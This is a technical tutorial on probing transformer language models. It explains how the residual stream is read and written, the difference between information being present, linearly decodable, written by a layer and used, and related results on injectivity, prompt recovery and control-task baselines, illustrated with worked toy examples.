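# What a probe of the residual stream shows: information present, linearly decodable, written and used

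## The residual stream, probes and the four claims

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text from the internal numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The property may be grammatical, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, or factual, such as whether a statement is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what neural networks encode.

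When a probe predicts a property well, papers often report that the model "represents" it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, places such claims on a scale of strength from "a correlated signal can be extracted" to "editing the signal steers the ...". Four claims cover most of what people mean: the information is present in the model's activations, a linear map can read it, a particular layer wrote it there, or later computation uses it. A good probe score is evidence for the first two, but it doesn't by itself show where the information came from or whether anything depends on it.

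### How a layer reads and writes

A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, called its embedding, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this design in terms that later surveys have adopted. Each token position has a residual stream, a vector to which each sublayer adds its output. The value of that vector at one layer and one position is the state, and what a sublayer adds is its update. "Read" means only that a sublayer multiplies the state by a matrix of learned weights, and "write" means only that it multiplies its own result by another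 matrix and adds the product to the state.

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, and multiplies the state at each of them by a matrix. The head's update is the weighted sum of the results. Information passes from one token position to another only through attention. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the state's entries, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and adds a fixed vector multiplied by the result.

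Write hₖ for the state after layer k, aₖ for the attention update and mₖ for the MLP update. Then

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

and, applying this from the bottom of the stack upwards,

hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ),

where h₀ is the embedding. The final state is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all updates. The output layer multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. Since multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, the score splits into one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, derive.

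Two consequences matter for probing. First, an update stays in the stream unless a later update cancels it, so a state holds whatever earlier layers left there, whether or not it is still needed. Second, many neurons share the stream's limited dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

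The formula needs some qualification. A sublayer normalises the state before reading it, rescaling it by a factor that depends on the state itself. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues treat this step as approximately linear and fold most of it into the neighbouring weights. Some recent models also do not use a plain sum. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the stream is several vectors wide, and at each layer a matrix that depends partly on the input mixes those vectors before the new update is added. Kimi (2026) built its Kimi K3 model on "attention residuals". *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that these form each state as a learned weighted combination of earlier sublayer outputs. In such models the state is still a weighted sum of the embedding and the updates, but the weights vary with the input, and an update can be much weaker by the time it reaches a later layer.

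### What a linear probe is

Suppose the property is whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A researcher collects sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", labels each one, runs the language model over them and stores the state at one layer and one position, say the last word before the verb. The language model's weights stay frozen throughout. The probe has one weight for each entry of the state, plus an offset, and its prediction is

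p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the state, w the vector of weights, b the offset, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the probability that the subject is plural. Training adjusts w and b on part of the examples to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability assigned to the correct label). The examples held out of training then show how well the probe predicts. For a numerical property the researcher drops σ and minimises squared error instead. Geometrically, a linear probe measures how far the state lies along a single direction. A nonlinear probe puts a small neural network in place of w·h.

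This procedure doesn't involve the layers above the one probed or the model's output, and it doesn't separate the updates that went into the state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys a long line of doubts about the method. It notes that, despite these doubts, researchers have taken good scores to show the "quality" of a representation, the "readability" or "extractability" of information, and sometimes how the model performs its task, often without defining these terms precisely.

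### An example with two coordinates

A very small model makes it possible to check every claim by hand. Its residual stream has two coordinates. At the position of interest the embedding is (0, 0). A property y is +1 or −1 with equal chance; it could stand for "plural" and "singular". An unrelated quantity n is a draw from the standard normal distribution, independent of y. In layer 1 an attention head fetches n from an earlier token and writes (n, n). In layer 2 another head fetches y and writes (y, 0). The state is then

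(0, 0) + (n, n) + (y, 0) = (y+n, n).

A reader is any later component that takes the state as input. Reader A outputs the sign of the first coordinate, y+n. It is wrong only when y is +1 and n is below −1, or when y is −1 and n is above +1. For either value of y, the probability of error is 15.9%, so reader A recovers y 84.1% of the time. Reader B outputs the sign of the second coordinate, n, which is independent of y, so it matches y half the time. A linear probe with weights 1 and −1 and no offset recovers y without error, because it computes (y+n) − n = y.

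The residual stream's individual coordinates have no special significance. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

### The four claims

A property Z is *present* in a state h if the two have non-zero mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) > 0.

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the state. In everyday terms, the claim is that "the state after layer 12 contains information about whether the subject is plural." How hard the information is to extract doesn't affect the mutual information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that measuring this quantity requires an arbitrarily powerful probe. In the example, y starts with one bit of uncertainty, and subtracting one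 coordinate from the other removes all of it, so the mutual information is one bit.

A property is *linearly decodable* from a state if a trained linear probe predicts it on held-out data better than suitable baselines do:

loss of the linear probe < loss of the baseline.

To show that a property is linearly decodable, a linear probe must at least beat a constant guess that ignores the state. In the example, the probe's error is zero. People usually express the claim as "Plurality is linearly encoded at layer 12" or "The model has a plural direction". The claim is always relative to a data set. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* describes a probe for the position of a robot's target object, trained on scenes in which the target is always a red mug. The probe may score well by tracking red mugs.

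A component *wrote* a property if its update made the property available in the state, or available in a given form. Let u be the component's update and D a measure of availability, either mutual information or the score of a linear probe. The test is whether

D(Z; h) > D(Z; h − u).

People who say "Layer 11 works out whether the subject is plural" are claiming that layer 11 wrote that information. In the example, removing layer 2's update leaves the state (n, n), from which nobody can recover y, so layer 2 wrote y. Removing layer 1's update leaves (y, 0), from which y is as easy to read as before, so layer 1 did not write it.

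The phrase "in a given form" is needed because of the MLP. The MLP's update is a function of the state at the same position, so adding it cannot increase the information the state holds about anything. The MLP can only change the form of information already in the state, for instance from nonlinear to linear. New information about the text reaches a position through attention.

Finally, later computation *uses* a property if changing the property in the state changes the output. Let f(h) be the output that the later layers compute from the state, and let h* be the same state with the value of Z changed and everything else left alone. Then Z is used if

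P( f(h*) ≠ f(h) ) > 0.

An everyday claim of use is "The model relies on the subject's number when it chooses between *is* and *are*." In the example, changing y to −y turns (y+n, n) into (−y+n, n). This never changes Reader B's output, but it changes Reader A's whenever n lies between −1 and +1, which is 68.3% of the time. Outside that range, n alone determines the sign. Use is therefore a matter of degree. In a trained model, researchers don't know beforehand which edit changes only Z, so they approximate it by erasing the property from the state or by swapping in activations from another input.

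Use also depends on which output one measures. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) constructs a model with two candidate answers that always picks answer zero, although its score for the other candidate determines the correct label exactly. A probe of the final state gets the label right on every one of the model's errors. The scores depend on the label, and the answer does not, because the step that selects the highest score throws the label away. Behind this lies a general inequality. The scores are a function of the final state R, and the answer is a function of the scores S, so uncertainty about Z can only stay the same or grow along the way:

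H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | answer).

### Which claims imply which

The only implications among the four claims are that each of the other three implies presence. Linear decodability implies presence because, if a property were independent of the state, no function of the state could beat the best constant guess on fresh data except by luck. Use implies presence because the state must contain a value to change. Writing implies presence because a component that writes a property makes it present in the resulting state.

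A later layer can remove what an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream. In the example, a third layer could do this with a head that attends to its own position, computes y as the difference of the two coordinates and writes (−y, 0). This removes y and returns the state to (n, n). Elhage and colleagues found hints of such deletion in trained models. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and appear to write the negative of what they read, and some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions.

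The remaining implications all fail. If the example has only reader B, y is present, perfectly decodable and written by layer 2, but nothing uses it. A probe at this state would score 100% even though the model's output carried no trace of y. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point with a simple network constructed so that the information a probe finds plays no causal role. This can also happen in trained models, because a state can contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing.

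Presence, decodability and use do not show that a layer wrote the information either. The embedding already identifies the token. Elhage and colleagues describe a direct path from the embedding to the output layer that helps a model predict, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The token's identity is present, linearly decodable and used along that path, although no layer wrote it. Similarly, a probe that succeeds at layer 30 may be reading information that layer 2 wrote and later layers left unchanged.

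A property can also be in use before any linear probe can find it. Let b and c be two independent random bits, each 0 or 1, and let the state be (b, c, 0). The property is their exclusive or, XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. Two MLP neurons are enough to compute it:

XOR = ReLU(b + c) − 2·ReLU(b + c − 1).

This gives 0 when the bits sum to 0, 1 when they sum to 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when they sum to 2. The MLP writes the result into the third coordinate, and the output layer reads only that coordinate.

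The state before the MLP contains full information about XOR, since the two bits determine it. But each bit alone is uncorrelated with XOR, so a linear probe trained on cross-entropy ends up with zero weights and predicts one half for every input. (A dividing line placed by hand can still get three of the four combinations right, which is a reason to judge the trained probe by its loss.) The output depends on this state only through XOR, even if one describes the model as using b and c here and computing XOR only afterwards. Flipping either bit alone changes both XOR and the output, while flipping both bits changes neither. A failed linear probe is therefore no evidence that a property is absent or unused, and Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

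The same bits show that writing does not imply linear decodability. Suppose b was already in the state and an attention head then copied c from an earlier token. The state held no information about XOR before the copy and complete information afterward, so the head wrote XOR, but in a form that a linear probe misses. Removing b would also destroy XOR, so whatever wrote b counts as a writer under the test too, although neither writer supplied XOR alone. After the MLP acts, XOR is linearly decodable, and the MLP counts as the writer of that linear form.

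In trained models, however, linear probes sometimes find XORs of features. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers the possibility that these XORs become linearly readable "by accident", as a side effect of other useful computation. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a mechanism, based on a toy network whose layer computes logical ANDs. A linear map on its neurons' outputs can read either a single input feature or the XOR of two features, but the XOR takes larger weights (up to 13.3, against 4 for the single feature). A probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights would therefore tend to learn the single feature, even if both fit its training data equally well. If the XORs are a by-product, they are decodable for reasons unrelated to whether any later part of the model reads them.

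| Claim | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Z is present in the state | Show non-zero mutual information, for instance with a flexible probe that beats a constant guess on held-out data | How hard Z is to extract; which component wrote it; whether anything uses it. A failed probe does not show absence |
| Z is linearly decodable | Train a linear probe on frozen states and compare its held-out loss with baselines | Whether the probe tracks Z or something correlated with it in the data; which component wrote Z; whether anything uses it |
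| A component wrote Z | Compare how available Z is with and without the component's update | Whether other components wrote copies or supplied a necessary part; whether Z survives to later layers; whether anything uses it |
| Later computation uses Z | Change Z in the state, leave the rest alone, and compare outputs | Whether the edit changed only Z; whether a backup copy elsewhere hid the effect; which component wrote Z; whether Z is linearly decodable |

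## Showing that information is present

A probe can show that a state contains information about a property, but not that the information is missing. For most properties of a prompt, a mathematical argument can establish whether the information is present before anyone trains a probe.

### Turning a probe's loss into bits

The entropy of a property Z measures how uncertain its value is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

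where p(z) is the probability of the value z. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A property that holds for 90% of texts has 0.47 bits, since guessing "yes" is usually right. The conditional entropy H(Z | h) is the average of −log₂ p(Z | h), and the mutual information is H(Z) − H(Z | h).

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(z | h) for a trained model. A probe supplies its own probabilities, q(z | h), and its cross-entropy on held-out examples is the average of −log₂ q(Z | h). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use the identity

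cross-entropy of the probe = H(Z | h) + average KL(p ‖ q).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(p/q) under the true probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the probe's probabilities are the true ones. The cross-entropy therefore never understates the remaining uncertainty, which gives a lower limit on the mutual information:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy of the probe.

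In one English dataset, part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe that predicted these tags from the vectors of BERT, a transformer in which every position attends to the whole sentence, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors therefore hold at least roughly 3.38 bits of information about the tag.

A better probe has a smaller KL term and so gives a tighter lower bound on the information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a researcher who wants to measure information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex, against the common advice to keep probes simple. A probe that does no better than the label frequencies shows only that I(Z; h) ≥ 0, which is true of any state. The linear probe that fails on XOR gives this bound of 0 bits, although the state holds the full bit.

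In the running example, with its state (y+n, n), suppose a probe sees only the first coordinate, x = y+n. The values of x form two bell curves, centred on +1 and −1, and Bayes' rule gives

p(y = +1 | x) = σ(2x).

A logistic probe with weight 2 and no offset outputs exactly this, so its KL term is zero. Its cross-entropy is 0.51 bits, so the first coordinate holds 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 bits about y. The second coordinate holds no information about y on its own, but the two together hold the full bit. A researcher who tested coordinates one at a time and kept only the informative ones would discard the second and lose about half the information.

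The calculation has to use cross-entropy rather than accuracy. A probe with weight 10 instead of 2 makes the same predictions and is right 84.1% of the time, but it assigns such high probability to its wrong predictions that its cross-entropy rises to 1.26 bits and the lower limit drops to −0.26 bits. Rescaling the probe's confidence on separate validation data corrects this overconfidence.

A researcher estimates H(Z) from the label frequencies, trains probes of several sizes and picks one on validation data. The researcher then computes that probe's cross-entropy on a test set used for neither training nor selection, since a large probe can memorise its training examples. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the one with the best validation score. If H(Z) minus the test cross-entropy exceeds zero by more than sampling error can explain, the information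 is present.

### Why a state holds what its text holds

The earlier inequality for states, scores and answers is a case of the data-processing inequality: applying a function to data cannot add information. For any function c,

I(Z; h) ≥ I(Z; c(h)).

Reader A's output, for example, holds 0.37 bits about y, compared with 0.49 for the coordinate whose sign it takes.

A model computes its states from its input text, so a state can hold no more information about a property than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues then add an assumption: no two sentences give the same vectors. In that case one could, in principle, look up which sentence produced the vectors. The sentence is then also a function of the vectors, the inequality applies in both directions, and

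I(Z; vectors) = I(Z; sentence).

BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much syntax as the sentence itself. The paper argues that searching for syntax in them is "nonsensical" on this definition, because the answer is known in advance.

To put probe results in proportion, the paper introduced control functions. These adapt an older baseline, the control task, which has a probe learn arbitrary labels. A control function c deliberately strips something out of the vector. The ones in the paper keep the identity of the word and drop its context. The gain is the information that this removes:

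gain = I(Z; h) − I(Z; c(h)) = H(Z | c(h)) − H(Z | h).

The researchers estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. Their main control replaced each BERT vector with a fastText vector, which is the same for a word wherever it occurs. For part of speech, BERT's gain over fastText was positive in only five languages and reached at most 8.8% of the tags' entropy (in Korean). Most words are not very ambiguous in part of speech. Dependency labels, such as "subject" or "object", depend more on context. For these labels, the gain was positive in every language, but the largest, in English, was 0.55 bits out of 4.48, or 12.2%.

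Six of the part-of-speech estimates were negative, down to −4.2% in Turkish, although the true gain cannot be negative. Each estimate subtracts one probe's cross-entropy from another's, and each cross-entropy includes an unknown error, its KL term, so the estimate can be above or below the true gain. With little training data, the BERT probe's error can be the larger of the two, which makes the estimate too low.

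A second control in the same experiment gave the probe one-hot vectors, which have one entry per word and identify the word exactly. A fastText vector cannot contain more information about the tag than the word's identity does. Yet in Tamil, with 6,329 training tokens, the probe was left with 1.57 bits of uncertainty about the tag from one-hot vectors and only 0.47 from fastText. The difference reflects how easily a probe can learn from each kind of vector.

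Even if the probes were perfect, the gain would equal the information that a sentence adds about a word's tag once the word is known. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this quantity is a property of the language and would be the same for any model whose vectors identify the sentence.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) later traced the problem to mutual information itself, which assumes that one knows the true probabilities. It instead measures how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. By this measure, processing a text can make information more available, but it can also make it less so. With very few examples, a learner using BERT's vectors predicted labels less well than one using the label frequencies alone. As the data grow, the measure approaches the true mutual information if the learner's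 family of probes can express the true probabilities. Otherwise, it approaches V-information, the amount that this family can extract.

### Different prompts, different states

In 2020, the assumption that no two sentences share the same vectors rested on an informal argument. There are only countably many sentences, and the space of real-valued vectors is so large that a coincidence has probability zero. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved this for decoder-only transformers, which, unlike BERT, never attend to later positions. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and the theorem concerns the function from a prompt to the final state at its last token.

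The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts. It also assumes that the model's components are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly near every point. ReLU does not qualify because it has a corner at zero, but the activation functions in all 18 language models that the researchers surveyed do. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must use finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the probability that any two different prompts share a final state is zero.

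The argument starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the distance between their states as a function of the weights θ:

d(θ) = ‖h(s; θ) − h(s′; θ)‖².

This function is also real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in the last token, switching off the layers and giving the two tokens different embeddings separates them. If they first differ earlier, setting an attention head to copy the token at that position separates them. The set of weights that make s and s′ collide therefore has zero volume. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of weights that make any pair collide also has zero volume, and random starting weights fall outside it with probability one.

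Each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map that, almost everywhere, stretches or bends the space of weights without flattening it. A continuous distribution of weights therefore stays continuous after each step, and the probability that the weights cause a collision stays at zero.

The researchers also looked for collisions in six trained models. They compared the last-token states of every pair among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and program code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last, while the collision threshold was 0.000001. For two smaller models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each and compared all the results. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per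 model.

In another test, they placed 10,000 different passages in front of the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predicted "dog" every time, but the states were still clearly different. The passage was still present in the state even though it didn't change the predicted word.

### Recovering the prompt

If each state belongs to only one prompt, it should be possible to recover the prompt from its states. The team's algorithm, SIPIT, does this one token at a time, using the model's weights and the states at every position of some layer. At the first position, it runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces a state that matches the observed one. It keeps that token and moves to the second position, where the state depends only on the recovered token and the one still unknown. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V trials.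 SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

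A failed recovery doesn't show that the information is missing. In a later experiment, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2's last layer and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. When they doubled the number of search steps and considered 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000, the figure rose to 97.5%. SIPIT's published code recovered 100% of a sample of such prompts. The first search had missed a third of the prompts even though the states contained enough information to identify them all. A failed probe may likewise have missed information that is present.

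### What follows for probing

If the prompt determines a property and the state identifies the prompt, then the state contains complete information about the property. Such properties include whether the subject is plural, whether a given statement is true, and whether a 300-digit number in the prompt is prime. The state contains the information about primality even though the layers may have computed nothing that helps test for it. The theorem also applies to random starting weights, so all this holds for an untrained model.

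Nikolaou and colleagues regard injectivity as a sound foundation for probing because it rules out missing information as the reason a probe fails. That is right, but injectivity also makes the information's presence almost certain in advance, so showing that presence with a probe reveals little about the model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) therefore identifies a different open question, which is how the recoverable information is arranged and how that arrangement relates to the directions the model uses for prediction.

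Presence is no longer automatic when the conditions of the theorem fail or when the prompt does not determine the property.

The theorem is about real numbers, but computers store states with limited precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to each layer separately, except for layers that cannot separate some pair of prompts whatever the weights. The embedding is one example, since at the last position it reflects only the last token. Von Strauss also points out that the guarantee for training does not cover low-precision arithmetic or the clipping of large gradients, both of which are common, so the case for real models rests partly on experiments.

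Von Strauss's own experiments mostly support it. Using 100,000 texts, he found no collisions at the usual 16-bit precision or when he rounded the states to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights rather than the states. Von Strauss also proves that the states remain distinct as long as rounding moves each one by less than half the smallest distance between any two.

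The running example shows what happens beyond that margin. Suppose the head in layer 1 also added 0.001y to the first coordinate, so that the state after layer 1 were (n + 0.001y, n). The difference between the coordinates would be 0.001y, so the state would already contain the full bit. If both coordinates were then rounded to the nearest 0.01, they would be equal in nine cases out of ten and provide no information about y. In the tenth case they would differ, and the sign of the difference would determine y, so about 0.1 bits would remain.

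Some prompts come close to this in practice. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a string of 1s with the same string plus another 1. It proves that, if the influence of position fades with distance, the two final states become arbitrarily similar as the string grows. In Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. Varying the digits delayed the effect, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart. This doesn't contradict injectivity, because two states can differ by less than the hardware can represent. Random samples of ordinary text are unlikely to include such pairs.

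The number of possible states also limits how much information a state can hold. A state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. Ordinary text is far more predictable than a random sequence of tokens and needs fewer bits per token. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single input vector can hold a long text, and puts the theoretical capacity well above what models use.

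**Properties the prompt doesn't determine.** If a prompt gives only partial evidence of its author's age, the state holds the same partial information and no more. If a property is independent of the prompt, like the result of a coin toss that the text doesn't mention, the state holds no information about it. A probe that seems to predict such a property does so by chance or because of a flaw in the data.

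In a decoder-only model, the state at "love" is identical in "love is blind" and "love thy neighbour", so a probe can tell the noun from the verb only at a later position.

If a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the prompt determines its entire answer. The state at the end of the prompt then contains complete information about a word the model will produce hundreds of tokens later, even if no component has begun to work out that word. Finding that information is therefore not evidence of planning. If the model instead samples its tokens at random, the state cannot determine which ones it will draw.

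*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the injectivity proof to the full list of next-token probabilities, so in the idealised case these probabilities also identify the prompt. The largest loss of information comes when the model reduces them to one token. A choice among 128,000 tokens can convey at most 17 bits, and a choice between "yes" and "no" at most one.

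Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured what linear probes can recover along the way. They showed three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. The probes had to name the target's colour out of eight, where chance is 12%:

| What the probe sees | Accuracy across the three models |
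|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 78–85% |
| The two scores for "yes" and "no" | 14% |
| The 30 to 40 highest scores | 60–84% |

The scores also contained information about attributes that the question had not mentioned, such as the object's size. The 14% does not prove that the colour is absent from the two scores, since a linear probe with only two inputs could easily miss it. The experiment does show that a few dozen scores still contain details of the image that a one-word answer cannot convey.

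## Showing that information is linearly decodable

A state holds nearly everything that the prompt determines, so it is usually more informative to ask what form a property takes there than whether it is present. Much of the argument about probing since 2015 is about how to show that this form is linear.

### What a linear reader can extract

Linear probes are a reasonable choice because attention heads, MLP neurons and the output layer all first apply a linear map to the normalised state. If a linear probe can predict a property from that state, a single neuron with suitable weights could compute the probe's score.

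A probe trained on raw states may pick up differences in overall size that normalisation removes before later components read the state. Training the probe on normalised states avoids this. The choice makes no difference in the running example, where the state is (y+n, n), because the sign of the first coordinate minus the second gives y, and dividing both coordinates by a positive number doesn't change that sign.

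When a model stores features as a sum of directions, a nonlinear probe may recover features that a linear probe misses. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares the number of dimensions needed for linear and nonlinear decoding. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. For nonlinear decoding, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. For linear decoding, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and no scheme can do much better. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the number of active features doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and quadruples those needed for linear decoding.

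Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure for exactly this situation. Let V be a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The V-information from a state h to a property Z is

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h),

where H_V(Z | h) is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can reach when it sees the state, and H_V(Z) is the lowest it can reach without seeing it. The definition requires that the family can always ignore its input, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. For linear regression, with a suitable choice of error model, it equals R² (the share of the property's variance that the regression explains) times that variance.

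In the running example, a linear probe recovers y exactly, so the linear V-information is the full bit.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. To a reader with unlimited computing power, it is as informative as the plain text, but a reader with limited power can predict almost nothing from it until it is decrypted. Similarly, the MLP that computes XOR leaves the mutual information at one bit but raises the linear V-information from zero to one bit.

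V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family of predictors is simple enough, the error of an estimate from N examples shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

### Training the probe

The researcher first needs labels that track the property and not something correlated with it. Suppose again that the property is whether a sentence's subject is plural. If every plural subject in the data ends in "s", the labels mark a spelling pattern as well as a grammatical one. The data should therefore include subjects such as "children", which is plural but doesn't end in "s", and "boss", which is singular but does. The researcher must also vary sentence length, topic and template independently of the label.

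The next step is to divide the examples into training, validation and test sets so that shortcuts fail on the test set. A random split puts "keys" in both the training and test sets, so a probe can score well by memorizing that "keys" is plural. Putting all occurrences of a word in the same set prevents this. The same applies to sentences that share a template and to near-duplicate sentences.

Random splits of small data sets can also push a probe's test accuracy below chance, even when the probe has found nothing systematic. Suppose a list contains ten statements about India, five true and five false, and the split puts all five true ones and three false ones in the training set. A probe that learns to label statements about India as true will then get both remaining statements wrong.

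For the probe itself, logistic regression is the usual choice. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, instead used ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights and has an exact solution:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY.

Here X holds one state per row, Y holds the labels, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It is useful to compare the linear probe with a small neural network trained on the same states. If the network does much better on held-out data, some of the information is in a nonlinear form. If it does worse, the problem is probably its training or size. Across six languages, Li and Subramani found that linear probes beat nonlinear ones by 20 to 50 percentage points at naming a word's dictionary form. The nonlinear probe had only 64 hidden units to distinguish thousands of dictionary forms.

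The penalty needs tuning on validation data, because it can hide a property as well as prevent memorisation. If one applies ridge regression to the running example, with the squared error averaged over examples, the weights come out proportional to (1+λ, −1). The probe's score is then proportional to

(1+λ)y + λn.

With no penalty, the score depends only on y. With λ = 1, the score is 2y + n. This has the wrong sign when n has the opposite sign to y and a magnitude greater than 2, so the probe errs 2.3% of the time. As λ grows, the second weight becomes negligible relative to the first, and accuracy falls towards the 84.1% of reader A, which uses only the first coordinate.

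The score then needs baselines. The simplest baseline always guesses the most common label, which is right 90% of the time if 90% of subjects are singular. A probe of the embedding layer shows how much can be decoded from the words alone. A probe of an untrained model shows how much can be decoded before the model learns anything. Belinkov also recommends an upper limit, such as the accuracy of a separate model trained to predict the property directly from the text.

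*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports untrained baselines for ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent layers instead of a transformer. The untrained version kept ELMo's trained embeddings but had random weights in all the layers above them. The probes were small nonlinear networks.

| Property | Embedding layer | First layer, untrained | First layer, trained |
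|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Relation between two nouns | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% |

For part of speech, the trained layer gains 6.5 points over the embeddings, and layers with random weights account for 4.4 of them. Random layers still mix in information from neighbouring words, and a probe can learn to use it. Reporting only the accuracy of 97.8% would therefore give a misleading impression of what ELMo had learned about parts of speech. For phrase type, training accounts for most of the gain.

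### Control tasks and the dispute about them

Belinkov traces the first probing studies to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. By 2018, researchers were raising doubts about the method. Hupkes and colleagues warned that a complex probe might infer features that the network does not use, and Zhang and Bowman found that untrained networks were a surprisingly strong baseline.

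Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned the worry into a test. They asked whether a successful probe had found structure in the states or had simply learned the task from its training examples. For every word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Keys" might become an adverb everywhere. Nothing about English links words to these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and measured it on ELMo's first layer:

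| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One-layer MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One-layer MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

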